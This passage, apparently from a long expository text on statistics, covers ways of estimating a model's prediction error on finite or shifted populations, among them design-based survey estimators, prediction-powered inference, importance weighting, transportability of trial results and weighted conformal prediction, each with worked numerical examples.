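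A lower death rate would not by itself explain a worse result. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that predicts 3.4 per cent for everyone scores 0.033 where 3.4 per cent of patients die and 0.026 where 2.7 per cent do. The underlying rates may also be the same. About 45 of Hospital 5's 1,672 patients died, and about 57 would have died at the other hospitals' rate. If all five hospitals had the same underlying rate, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

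## Can prediction error on a finite population be known without assuming a distribution?

Every outside test of a model requires someone to judge whether the test site resembles the place where the model will be used. Statisticians can avoid this judgement by drawing the labelled units at random from the target population. Because they set each unit's chance of selection, they can estimate the model's error on $U$ without assuming anything about $P$. *Sample survey theory and methods* credits the approach to Jerzy Neyman. He showed in 1934 that large enough random samples give confidence intervals that are wrong no more often than stated, "whatever the unknown properties of the population".

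### Weighting by the chance of selection

Suppose developers fitted a model before the statisticians drew a sample $s$ from $U$. The loss $L_i$ on each unit is then a fixed number, though only the losses in $s$ are known. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each observed loss by the unit's inclusion probability:

$$\hat R_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in s}\frac{L_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Horvitz and Thompson published it in 1952, and Narain had proposed it a year earlier. With $I_i$ defined as before, the expected value is

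$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R_{HT}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in U}\frac{\mathbb{E}[I_i]\,L_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in U} L_i = R_U,$$

because $\mathbb{E}[I_i] = \pi_i$. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the design could produce equals the true value.

Suppose a detector flags 40,000 of the 600,000 websites in a register. Reviewers check a random 400 of the flagged websites ($\pi_i = 1/100$) and a random 560 of the others ($\pi_i = 1/1{,}000$). They find 380 false alarms and one missed platform. The estimated number of mistakes is $380 \times 100 + 1 \times 1{,}000 = 39{,}000$, an error rate of 6.5 per cent. Without the weights, the estimated rate would be 381 out of 960, or 40 per cent. The standard error is about 0.2 points, and most of it comes from the one missed platform, which has a weight of 1,000.

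*Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (2026) applies the same estimator to machine learning losses that depend on pairs of units. AUROC also depends on pairs, since it compares a patient who develops sepsis with one who does not.

The same weights can correct a total predicted by a model. The office did this with its regression tree, using what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. It adds up the model's predictions $\hat y_i$ for the whole population, then adds the sampled units' errors, each divided by $\pi_i$. By the argument above, the weighted errors add up on average to $\sum_{i \in U}(y_i - \hat y_i)$, so the predictions cancel and the estimate equals the true total on average. This holds however good or bad the predictions are, provided the developers fitted the model beforehand.

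A hypothetical country has four businesses. The office always surveys the large one, D, and picks one of the three small ones at random, so $\pi_i$ is 1 for D and 1/3 for the others. Turnover is in millions.

| Business | Actual turnover | Good model | Misleading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 35 | 10 |
| D | 100 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 160 | 150 | 160 |

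If the office draws A, the estimate with the good model is $150 + 3 \times (10 - 12) + (100 - 85) = 159$. The same calculation applies to the other samples.

| Sample | Horvitz–Thompson | Difference estimator, good model | Difference estimator, misleading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 130 | 159 | 100 |
| B and D | 160 | 171 | 160 |
| C and D | 190 | 150 | 220 |
| Average | 160 | 160 | 160 |
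| Standard deviation | 24 | 9 | 49 |

All three methods are right on average, but the good model reduces the spread by almost two thirds and the misleading one doubles it. Under simple random sampling, the variance of the estimated mean is $(1 - n/N)\,S_e^2/n$, where $S_e^2$ is the variance of the errors $y_i - \hat y_i$ in $U$. A model therefore reduces this variance when its errors vary less than the outcomes do. Survey statisticians often use the generalised regression estimator, which multiplies the predictions by a coefficient estimated from the sample. The coefficient is close to zero when the predictions carry no information, so using them does little harm.

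### When the sample also trains the model

The proof fails if the office fits the model to the same sample it uses for the correction. A program that memorises the sampled businesses predicts each of them perfectly, so the correction is zero, however badly it predicts the rest. Sanguiao Sande and Zhang (2020), in *Design-unbiased statistical learning in survey sampling*, therefore call the discrepancies residuals on units that trained the model and errors on units that did not. Survey statisticians often use residuals anyway, because with simple models the bias vanishes as the sample and population grow. T. M. F. Smith objected in 1994 that such a limit does not directly apply to one given population.

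Sanguiao Sande and Zhang remove the bias by splitting the sample at random into a training part $s_1$ and a test part $s_2$. They fit the model to the training part, which gives every other unit a prediction $\hat y_i = \mu(x_i, s_1)$, and estimate the total as

$$\hat T_1 = \sum_{i \in s_1} y_i + \sum_{i \notin s_1}\hat y_i + \sum_{i \in s_2}\frac{y_i - \hat y_i}{\pi_{2i}},$$

where $\pi_{2i}$ is the chance that unit $i$ ends up in the test part, given $s_1$. Once $s_1$ is settled, the model is fixed and $s_2$ is a probability sample of the units outside $s_1$. The estimator is then a known sum plus a difference estimator for everything else. It is unbiased whichever training part the split produces, so it is unbiased overall, for any learning algorithm.

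Splitting the sample leaves fewer units for training the model and fewer still for the correction. If the model predicts the training mean for everyone, a single split estimates everything outside $s_1$ from the test part alone. Averaging the estimator over many random splits of the same sample remedies this. When the model predicts the training mean, averaging over all the splits that leave out one unit gives the ordinary sample mean, so nothing is lost. But the model has to be refitted for each split, which takes a lot of computation if the model is large.

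### Representative training

Offices often want a plainer estimator that adds the observed outcomes to the predictions for the unsampled units, without any weights:

$$\hat T = \sum_{i \in s} y_i + \sum_{i \notin s}\hat y_i.$$

This is usually biased. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* works out when the test errors reveal that bias. It treats two steps as random, the draw of the sample from $U$ and the draw of the training set from the sample. Training is representative if, for every unit $i$,

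$$\mathbb{E}[\mu(x_i, s_1) \mid i \in s_2] = \mathbb{E}[\mu(x_i, s_1) \mid i \notin s].$$

In words, the model's average prediction for a unit must be the same whether the unit is in the test part or outside the sample altogether. This holds for every possible algorithm if and only if, for every training set that leaves unit $i$ out,

$$\pi_{2i} = \frac{\pi_i - \Pr(i \in s_1)}{1 - \Pr(i \in s_1)}.$$

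The right-hand side does not contain $s_1$, so a unit's chance of becoming a test unit must not depend on which units trained the model.

Suppose we draw a random sample of two units from a population of four, then randomly choose one of the two for training and use the other for testing. If unit 1 is the test unit, the training unit is 2, 3 or 4, each with probability 1/3. If unit 1 is not in the sample, the sample is {2, 3}, {2, 4} or {3, 4}, and the training unit is again 2, 3 or 4, each with probability 1/3. Any model therefore has the same average prediction for unit 1 in both cases.

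Now suppose the design can only produce the samples {1, 2} and {3, 4}, as when a survey picks one of two villages and visits both its households. Every unit still has a one in two chance of selection. But when unit 1 is the test unit, the model has always learnt from its neighbour, unit 2, and when unit 1 is not sampled, the model has learnt from the other village. The test errors therefore measure how well the model predicts a household from its neighbour, but the office needs predictions for households in the village it did not visit.

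If training is representative, the office can correct the predictions for the unsampled units. Under simple random sampling, it averages the test errors over all the splits and subtracts the result from every prediction. For example, a population has 101 units. Unit 1 has feature $x = 1$ and outcome $y = 1$, unit 2 has $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, and the other 99 have $x = 0$ and $y = 0$. The true rate of positives is $1/101 \approx 0.0099$. The office samples 20 units at random and predicts each of the other 81 from its nearest neighbour, the sampled unit with the closest value of $x$.

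| What the sample contains | Probability | Error in the predicted number of positives |
|---|---|---|
| not unit 1 | 0.802 | −1 |
| unit 1 but not unit 2 | 0.160 | +1 |
| both | 0.038 | 0 |

The average error is $-0.642$ positives, or about $-0.008$ per unsampled unit. The method predicts a rate of 0.002 on average, below the true rate of 0.0099, because unit 1's outcome can only be copied to unit 2. The correction makes the bias exactly zero.

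The correction makes the predicted count less accurate here. The overestimates balance the underestimates across samples, but the typical (root-mean-square) error rises from 1.0 to 2.1. When the sample lacks unit 1, all the test errors are zero and the corrected predictor still misses the positive. When the sample contains unit 1 but not unit 2, and half the sample trains the model, the correction adds 0.05 to every prediction, so the office expects about 4.6 positives among 81 units that have none.

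Removing bias can lower the overall error when the sample contains more information. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* also includes a simulated population of 10,000 units with a sharply curved relation between feature and outcome. In samples of 1,000, predicting from the five nearest neighbours gave a mean squared error of 0.051 for the population mean, compared with 0.049 for the plain sample mean. The bias-corrected version, averaged over splits, had an error of 0.023.

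### The same formula under two names

In 2023, machine learning researchers published a similar method, prediction-powered inference, which combines many predictions with a few expert labels. Mozer (2026) showed in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the method's formula for a mean is identical to the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman described in 1976. The method's tuned version is the generalised regression estimator.

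As Mozer explains, prediction-powered inference by default treats the labelled and unlabelled units as independent random draws from the same distribution, and it estimates the mean of that distribution. Suppose a language model has scored 1,000 essays and teachers have marked a random 200 of them. The model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and its errors, which are unrelated to the scores, have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.063 points for the mean of those 1,000 essays and 0.095 for the mean of the distribution they came from. If there were 100,000 essays and teachers still marked 200, both standard errors would be 0.071.

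Prediction-powered inference has the advantage of working where nobody has a list to sample from, such as next month's queries to a chatbot. Its users also often want to know about a process rather than one set of essays. The method extends to regression coefficients and quantiles, and Mozer thinks survey statisticians should adopt these extensions and their software. But independence is an assumption unless someone drew the labelled units at random. If teachers marked the most legible essays, the correction measures the model's error on legible essays. Mozer adds that a company may update its language model between the scoring of the labelled and unlabelled texts, in which case the correction measures the error of a different model from the one that scored the unlabelled texts.

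Some of this work has since moved towards survey practice. Egami and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, control each document's chance of being labelled by an expert, and their results hold however biased the language model's labels are. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) calculates uncertainty over the sampling alone, with the population and the predictor held fixed. Its guarantee is a large-sample approximation, not exact unbiasedness. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, address the case where the labelled data must also train the model. Like Sanguiao Sande and Zhang, they reuse the labels, and they found this consistently more precise than setting some aside for training.

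### Royall's objection

Richard Royall, who developed the model-based approach to surveys in 1970, regarded the problem as prediction. Once the office has its sample, it knows the outcomes of the sampled units exactly and is uncertain only about the rest. It can predict those with a good model of how outcomes depend on features. On this view, as long as selection depended only on those features, the units' inclusion probabilities do not matter, because they describe samples that the office did not draw.

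A small example in Zhang, Sanguiao-Sande and Lee's slides, *Design-based predictive inference*, shows how much prediction error can depend on the sample. The population has four units, with values 1, 2, 3 and 6. The office samples two at random and uses their mean to predict each of the other two.

| Sample | Mean squared error on the unsampled units | Estimate from the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 11.25 | 0.75 |
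| 1 and 3 | 8.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 and 6 | 1.25 | 18.75 |
| 2 and 3 | 7.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 6 | 5.00 | 12.00 |
| 3 and 6 | 9.25 | 6.75 |
| Average | 7.00 | 7.00 |

The estimate is $(1 + 1/n)\,s_y^2$, where $s_y^2$ is the variance of the sampled values. It is unbiased, since both columns average 7, but it is badly wrong for most individual samples. Zhang and Lee (2023), in *Design-based individual prediction*, note that a model of independent, identically distributed outcomes leads to the same number with a different meaning. Under the model, it estimates the average over outcomes that might have occurred for the sample actually drawn, whereas under the design it estimates the average over samples. Royall's side can therefore do no better here with the values alone. It does better if the register shows that the two unsampled units employ far more staff than the sampled ones, because an office that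 has drawn 1 and 2 would then know that its sample is unusual. An average over all six samples does not use that information.

Models also tend to be more accurate. The slides report a test on Spain's structural business survey, which covers about two million businesses. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate from about 80,000 businesses had a relative error of 4 per cent. With half the sample, a random forest's predictions for the unsampled businesses reduced the error to 2 per cent. The exactly unbiased version, with the same forest and half sample, had an error of 4 per cent. The office accepted a small estimated bias in exchange for a much smaller spread.

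The argument against relying on the model is that it may be wrong in a way the data do not reveal. In simulations where units with larger outcomes were more likely to enter the sample, Zhang and colleagues compared two estimates of a linear regression's mean squared error on the unsampled units.

| Sampling | Actual error | Cross-validation | Design-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 8.4 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
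| Chances vary by 15% | 8.6 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Chances vary by 30% | 9.0 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Chances vary by 45% | 9.9 | 7.0 | 9.3 |

As selection became more uneven, the actual error rose and the cross-validation estimate fell, until the estimate was 29 per cent too low. Cross-validation treats the sample as typical of the population. The design-based estimate was also too low, but by only 6 per cent.

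Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*, argue that the controversy between models and designs "disappears". In their view, Statistics Spain can predict the unsampled units with any model, however crude, and use the random sample only to measure the bias and mean squared error of the result. In one simulation, a regression that left out one of the two relevant features still had less than half the mean squared error of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

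When there is a probability sample, the approach settles which estimator to prefer, because an office can compare the measured errors of as many models as it can refit. The comparison needs enough test units. The estimated mean squared error was almost worthless with two and became reasonably steady with twenty. But the measured error is still an average over samples, which is Royall's complaint, and the method does not apply without a probability sample.

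### Where the guarantee stops

The estimators need a known, non-zero chance of selection for every unit. If some units have no chance, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator in effect counts their loss as zero. Suppose a survey leaves out the 30 per cent of businesses with the fewest workers, and a model is wrong on 20 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. The true error rate is 13 per cent, but the estimate averages 7 per cent. Dividing by the number of covered businesses instead gives 10 per cent, which is correct for the covered businesses but does not measure the error on the others.

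Non-response, which occurs in almost every survey of people or businesses, has a similar effect. A unit's chance of being observed is $\pi_i$ multiplied by its chance of answering, which the office does not know. Suppose the office samples 1,000 businesses, 600 answer, and the model errs on 10 per cent of those 600. In 1946 Hansen and Hurwitz proposed drawing a random subsample of those who did not reply by post and interviewing them in person. If the office interviews a random 100 of the 400 that did not answer and finds that the model errs on 25 per cent, the combined estimate is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 25 = 16$ per cent. This keeps the guarantee only if all 100 agree to an interview. Otherwise the office has to make a modelling assumption about the businesses that refused.

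A total can also be correct when its parts are wrong. In Mozer's example, a language model scores essays from the treated and control groups of students in a trial. It scores the treated group correctly but gives the control group half a point too little. A single correction, estimated from both groups together, adds the same amount to each, so the estimated effect of the treatment is still half a point too high. Labelling more essays does not help. Estimating a separate correction for each group does, but it requires enough labelled essays in both.

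Even less can be known about the error for individual units. Suppose 20 per cent of the businesses with certain features are innovative. A classifier that labels a random fifth of them innovative gets the total right on average, but it classifies only 68 per cent of them correctly. One that labels none of them innovative is right for 80 per cent of them but gives a total of zero. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* reports a real case with 10,000 satellite images, some showing coffee fields. With one set of features, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated share of coffee fields from 1.8 percentage points to 0.1, but accuracy for single images fell from 94.4 to 92.2 per cent. The correction moved some probabilities below 0 or above 1, and the classifier had to cut them off at those limits.

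The design can provide an average error. Zhang and Lee give an unbiased estimate of the total squared error that a predictor makes on the unsampled units, using the test errors from repeated splits. An office can therefore estimate how far off its predictions typically are, but not how far off its prediction for a particular bakery is, because that bakery's outcome is a single fixed number that the sample did not include.

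The guarantee also does not extend to next year. A business that opens in January had no chance of selection last autumn, and a business that was already in the register may have a different turnover by then. An office that drew a perfect sample, with full response, knows its model's error on last autumn's population to within a stated margin. For the next population, it has to either assume that the economy has not changed much and reuse that figure, or draw another sample.

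## What can be said about a target population from which no outcomes were sampled?

A statistical office cannot sample next year's turnover, and a company that sells a model to a hospital abroad may have no outcomes from that hospital. But both often know the inputs. The business register lists each firm's size and industry long before the firm reports its turnover, and the hospital records patients' ages and diagnoses when they arrive.

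### Reweighting a test score

Suppose developers tested a model on 900 small businesses and 100 large ones. The model erred on 5 per cent of the small ones and 20 per cent of the large ones, so its test error was 6.5 per cent. In the target population, half the businesses are large. If the model's error rate for each size of business is the same there as in the test, its overall error there is $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 20 = 12.5$ per cent.

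Importance weighting extends this calculation to any set of features. Let $w(x) = P(x)/P_{tr}(x)$, which is how many times more common the features $x$ are in the target than in training. Then

$$R_P(f) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x] = \sum_x P_{tr}(x)\,w(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{P_{tr}}\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

Each test unit's loss has weight $w(x)$, which in this example is $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ for a small business and $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for a large one. The derivation assumes that $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same in both populations, so that the average loss at each $x$ is the same too. It also assumes that every kind of target unit occurs in training, because $w(x)$ is undefined where $P_{tr}(x) = 0$. Statisticians call this second assumption overlap, or positivity.

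Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, because a few units account for much of it. The 100 large businesses carry half the total weight. A common rule of thumb gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360.$$

The 1,000 test businesses thus give an estimate about as precise as a random sample of 360 businesses from the target population would. The rule assumes that losses vary equally everywhere. In this example they vary more among large businesses, and the weighted estimate has a standard error of 2.0 points, the same as a random sample of about 265 target businesses would give.

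*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) links this loss to the distance between the two sets of inputs. The average squared weight in training equals $1 + \chi^2$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. If the divergence is finite, the error of a weighted proportion shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, as usual. If it is infinite, the error shrinks more slowly. The divergence can be infinite even when there is no visible gap in coverage. For example, if a feature is normally distributed with the same mean in both populations, the divergence is infinite once the target variance is at least twice the training variance. At three times, Pournaderi's results imply, under a further condition on extreme units, that the error shrinks roughly as $1/n^{1/3}$, so halving it takes about eight times as much data instead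 of four.

Developers rarely know $w$, and estimating two densities over many features is hard. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, recommend the simpler method of training a classifier to tell training units from target units, as Ben-David and colleagues did to estimate their divergence. The classifier's odds that a unit with features $x$ comes from the target are proportional to $w(x)$, and rescaling the weights to average 1 removes the constant of proportionality. With 1,000 businesses from each population, the odds for a large business are 500 to 100, so the weight is again 5.

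The model under test does not have to be correct, since the method only averages its observed losses. Not every difference between the populations matters. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a feature a prediction error modifier if it is related to the size of the model's error. If the target has more firms in coastal towns but the model errs equally often there and inland, the weights do not need to account for location.

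The same weights can improve the fit of a model that is too simple. In the earlier example, $y = x^2$ and a developer fits a straight line to features spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the target features lie in the same range but lean towards 1, with density $2x$, the weight is $2x$. The weighted line is $1.2x - 0.3$, and its mean squared error on the target is $1/300$, compared with $1/180$ for the unweighted line. If the target features lie between 1 and 2, there are no training points to weight, so the method cannot be used.

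When the office knows the features of every unit in $U$, it can weight to match the mix of features in $U$ itself. The result is still an expected loss, and the actual loss on $U$ will differ from it by chance.

### How wrong the weights could be

Developers can check overlap by looking for target units that resemble no training unit, but without target outcomes they cannot check whether the outcome depends on the features in the same way in both populations. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) calls the assumption that it does "untestable". Recording more features makes this assumption more plausible, since fewer differences between the populations remain hidden. But it also makes overlap less plausible, because it is harder to find training units that match the target units on every feature.

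One response is to assume a limit on how wrong the weights can be. Ek and Zachariah (2023), in *Externally Valid Policy Evaluation from Randomized Trials Using Additional Observational Data*, derive bounds on losses that hold if the true odds of coming from the target differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. In the business example, the worst case multiplies the weight of every misclassified business by $\Gamma$ and divides every other weight by $\Gamma$, which multiplies the odds of an error by $\Gamma^2$. The best case does the reverse. The estimate of 12.5 per cent becomes a range of 6 to 24 per cent with $\Gamma = 1.5$ and 3 to 36 per cent with $\Gamma = 2$. These ranges do not allow for sampling error.

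To choose $\Gamma$, Ek and Zachariah leave out a measured feature and see how much the odds change. In data on seafood consumption and mercury in the blood, leaving out age, income or education changed the odds by less than a factor of 2. They conclude that a $\Gamma$ between 1.5 and 2 is credible if any unmeasured factor is weaker than these three. Nobody can verify that condition from the data, but a doctor or an economist can argue about it more easily than about a bare claim that the populations are alike.

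### Carrying a trial's result to other people

Medical researchers face the same problem when a randomised trial enrols different people from those who will take the drug. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 10 percentage points in people under 65 and by 2 points in older people. The average effect is then 9.2 points in a trial where 90 per cent of participants are under 65, but 6 points in a clinic where half the patients are.

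Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, distinguish generalising, where a trial's participants belong to the target population, from transporting, where at least some come from outside it. In both cases, researchers can estimate the treatment's effect in the target population only if they have measured every characteristic that changes the effect and differs between the two populations. Every kind of target patient must also have had some chance of joining the trial, a condition that fails when a cancer trial enrols no African Americans. The treatment must be the same in both populations, and taking part in the trial must not itself change the effect. When transporting, researchers cannot adjust for a characteristic that separates the populations completely. For example, a trial run only in teaching hospitals contains no information on how the effect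 differs in community clinics.

The arithmetic of weights also applies. Demirel, Alaa and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-powered Generalization of Causal Inferences*, treat the transport of a trial as covariate shift. For patients in $K$ groups, they show that the mean squared error of an estimated average outcome in the target is approximately

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2\,\frac{\sigma_k^2}{n_k},$$

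where $p_k$ is the share of group $k$ in the target, $n_k$ the number of trial patients from that group who received the treatment, and $\sigma_k^2$ the variance of their outcomes. If the variances are equal, this is the variance divided by $n_{\text{eff}}$. A trial of 200 people might treat 100, of whom 90 are under 65. For a target population that is half older people, those 100 are worth 36.

Demirel and colleagues conclude that trials of about 200 people are often too small for their results to be transported this way. They propose training a model on a large set of ordinary patient records and using the trial only to estimate the model's bias. In their simulations, this did much better than using the trial alone when the records were good, and about as well when they were not. It still requires the trial's results to hold for target patients with the same measured characteristics.

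A target that matches the trial on average can still be hard to predict one unit at a time. Tipton and Mamakos (2023), in *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects*, analyse trials whose results people use to predict the effect on a particular school or patient. With one feature and a linear model, an error in the estimated slope matters more for units further from the sampled mean, and the slope itself is harder to estimate when the sampled units are all alike. If $V$ is the variance of the estimated average effect, the variance from estimating the model, averaged over the target, is

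$$V\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_A^2} + \frac{(\mu_B - \mu_A)^2}{\sigma_A^2}\right),$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A^2$ are the feature's mean and variance in the sampled population, and $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B^2$ those in the target. A random sample of the target gives $2V$. A sampled population with the same mean but half the standard deviation gives $5V$. One with twice the standard deviation gives $1.25V$, which is better than a random sample, provided that the relation really is linear.

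A trial of an online mathematics programme in North Carolina was planned for 80 schools and meant to inform schools across the United States. On five characteristics, the state's schools had a similarity index of 0.95 with the nation's, close to what a random sample would give. But North Carolina's schools vary less than the nation's, and by Tipton and Mamakos's measure of distance, this raises the variance from estimating the model by almost 80 per cent.

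They calculate that weighting would reduce the penalty to 42 per cent, so that 113 North Carolina schools would give the same precision as 80 from the whole country. This is probably too optimistic, because the calculation uses the effective-sample-size rule, which suits averages better than slopes. If the linear model is right and its errors have equal variance, weighting cannot reduce the penalty, because the Gauss–Markov theorem implies that no weighted fit is more precise than ordinary regression. Part of the calculated reduction may come from excluding the 1.7 per cent of schools that had no counterpart in the state. Weighting is more useful when the linear model is wrong, for the reason shown by the straight line fitted to $x^2$.

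### Units unlike any in the training data

North Carolina had counterparts for almost all American schools. When Tipton and Mamakos compared 35 states with a national set of 9,175 elementary schools, some states had counterparts for less than 40 per cent of the set. In five states, a single school would have carried at least a quarter of the total weight.

Let $W$ be the share of the target population that the training data do not cover. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the model's mean loss on the covered units is $r$, then

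$$(1 - W)\,r \;\le\; R_P(f) \;\le\; (1 - W)\,r + W.$$

With $W = 0.2$ and $r = 0.05$, the mean loss lies between 0.04 and 0.24. The range is always $W$ wide, and testing more covered units does not narrow it. Squared loss on a quantity such as turnover has no maximum, so in that case the mean loss has no upper limit.

Only an assumption about the uncovered units can narrow the range. If the developers assume that the model's mean loss on these units is at least as high as on the covered units, and at most three times as high, the overall mean loss lies between 0.05 and 0.07. This narrower range is only as well supported as that assumption.

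The economist Charles Manski has long argued for reporting ranges of this kind. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (OOS means out-of-sample), apply the idea to choosing a predictor. They object that cross-validation judges a predictor on one sample, usually from one population. Following the statistician Abraham Wald, they want developers to specify every pair of training and target populations they consider possible, then judge a method by its performance over all the training samples each pair could yield. Dominitz and Manski favour the method with the smallest maximum regret across the pairs, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best prediction for that pair.

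If 5 per cent of covered businesses are innovative and 20 per cent of the target is uncovered, the true share $\mu$ lies between 4 and 24 per cent. Under squared loss, the regret from predicting a share $p$ is $(p - \mu)^2$. Predicting 5 per cent, which assumes that uncovered businesses are innovative at the same rate as covered ones, has a maximum regret of $0.19^2 \approx 0.036$. Predicting 14 per cent, the middle of the range, has a maximum regret of 0.01.

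The answer depends on which populations the developer considers possible. Someone who is sure that the uncovered firms innovate no more often than the rest can restrict $\mu$ to between 4 and 5 per cent, and should predict 4.5. Dominitz and Manski think developers should choose these populations separately for each application. An advantage of their approach is that developers must write down how the future might differ from the past.

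The main obstacle is computation. The example has only one unknown share because it treats the rate among covered businesses as known. With a finite sample, the developer also has to consider every possible value of that rate and average over the samples each value could produce. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million combinations, each with its own unknown rate. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that the method is often computationally demanding, and they call on machine learning researchers to help make more cases solvable.

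### Maps that mark their own limits

Ecologists who make global maps with machine learning have inputs for every target unit, because satellites or climate datasets supply features such as temperature and rainfall for each cell of the map. They measure the outcome at only a limited number of field sites. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, cite a global map of nematodes (small soil worms) that includes predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although no training data came from either region.

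They propose estimating the area of applicability, the part of a map where they expect the cross-validation error to hold on average. They rescale each feature to the same spread and multiply it by its importance in the fitted model. Each map cell's score is its distance to the nearest training site in these features, divided by the average distance between training sites. A cell with a score of 0 has the same features as some training site.

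Meyer and Pebesma derive the threshold from the training sites. They score each site by its distance to the nearest site in a different cross-validation fold, because the model that predicts it is trained only on the other folds. Any cell that scores above the 95th percentile of these values falls outside the area.

They tested several thresholds on 972 simulated tasks, each with 25 to 100 random sites and a made-up variable that depended on the climate of Europe. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average, for a variable that ran from 0 to 1 in their worked example. Outside the area, the error was considerably higher. The usual uncertainty measure for a random forest, the spread of its trees' predictions, does not show this increase, because the trees can make similar predictions far from any data.

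In these simulations, the same formula linked climate to the outcome everywhere. In reality, two places with the same climate may have different soils or land use, and the score ignores any feature that the developers did not record. It also gives little weight to features that mattered little in training. If frost affects a plant only below a temperature that none of the training sites reached, frost will have little importance in the model and will barely affect the score.

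Some mapmakers now publish the area of applicability with their results. *Crowdsourced biodiversity monitoring fills gaps in global plant trait mapping* presents predictions for every cell with enough input data except permanent water, and provides a mask of this area with each map. Later versions of Meyer and Pebesma's software also count how many training sites lie close to each cell, according to *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024). This helps because a single nearby site is weak support for a prediction.

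### Intervals that widen when the data run out

Conformal prediction gives a range for each unit's outcome instead of labelling the unit safe or unsafe. Developers apply a fitted model to a fresh set of units with known outcomes, called the calibration set, and record how far off each prediction was. If 90 per cent of the errors are below 12, the interval for a new unit is the prediction plus or minus 12, with a small adjustment for sample size. When the new unit comes from the same distribution, its outcome falls in the interval at least 90 per cent of the time, however bad the model is.

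Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended this to targets with a different mix of inputs. For a new unit with features $x$, each calibration unit receives the weight

$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)},$$

and the new unit's own weight, $w(x)$ over the same sum, goes to an infinitely large error. The interval extends to the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 90 per cent. The guarantee then holds again, provided that $P(Y \mid X)$ is unchanged and the developers know $w$.

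They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, repeating the experiment over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary 90 per cent intervals contained 90.2 per cent of outcomes when the training and test inputs had the same distribution. When they changed the distribution of the test inputs, coverage fell to 82.2 per cent, and weighting with the true $w$ brought it back to 90.8 per cent.

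The infinite error matters when the calibration set has few units like the new one. Suppose the set has only 40 businesses, 36 small and 4 large, with the earlier weights of 0.56 and 5. The weights sum to about 40. A new large business adds 5, so its share is $5/45$, or 11 per cent. The 40 calibration businesses then hold only 89 per cent of the weight, so a 90 per cent interval has to be infinitely wide. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states this rule exactly. The method therefore gives an infinite interval where the data cannot support a finite one, whereas a point prediction is finite even there.

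The coverage guarantee is an average over target units and calibration samples. Intervals with 90 per cent coverage overall may cover 97 per cent of small businesses and 83 per cent of large ones. An unlucky calibration set can also make the intervals too narrow for every later unit. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that uneven weights increase this second risk, that the increase is inherent in the shift, and that developers can protect themselves by aiming for higher coverage than they need.

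In practice, developers estimate $w$, and errors in the estimate can undo the guarantee. But Pournaderi shows that weights estimated from the calibration inputs can be more precise than the true ones. For example, if large businesses make up 12 per cent of the calibration set instead of the expected 10, the estimated weights correct for the excess, while the true weights do not.

### Why some target outcomes are needed

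All these methods take $P(Y \mid X)$ from the training data. To see whether target inputs could reveal a change in it, suppose a symptom appears in 80 per cent of patients with a disease and in 10 per cent of other patients. Half the patients in the training data have the disease, and a model diagnoses it whenever the symptom is present. At a new hospital, 17 per cent of patients have the symptom. Two explanations fit this figure equally well.

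| At the new hospital | If only the mix of inputs changed | If only the disease's frequency changed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 30% | 10% |
| Patients the model misdiagnoses | 17% | 11% |

Under covariate shift, the probability of a diagnosis given the symptom is the same as in training, so weighting by $P(x)/P_{tr}(x)$ gives the correct error. Under label shift, the prevalence correction applies instead. Sampling a million more patients without diagnoses would estimate the 17 per cent more precisely but would not rule out either column. If the relation between symptom and diagnosis may have changed in any way, the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

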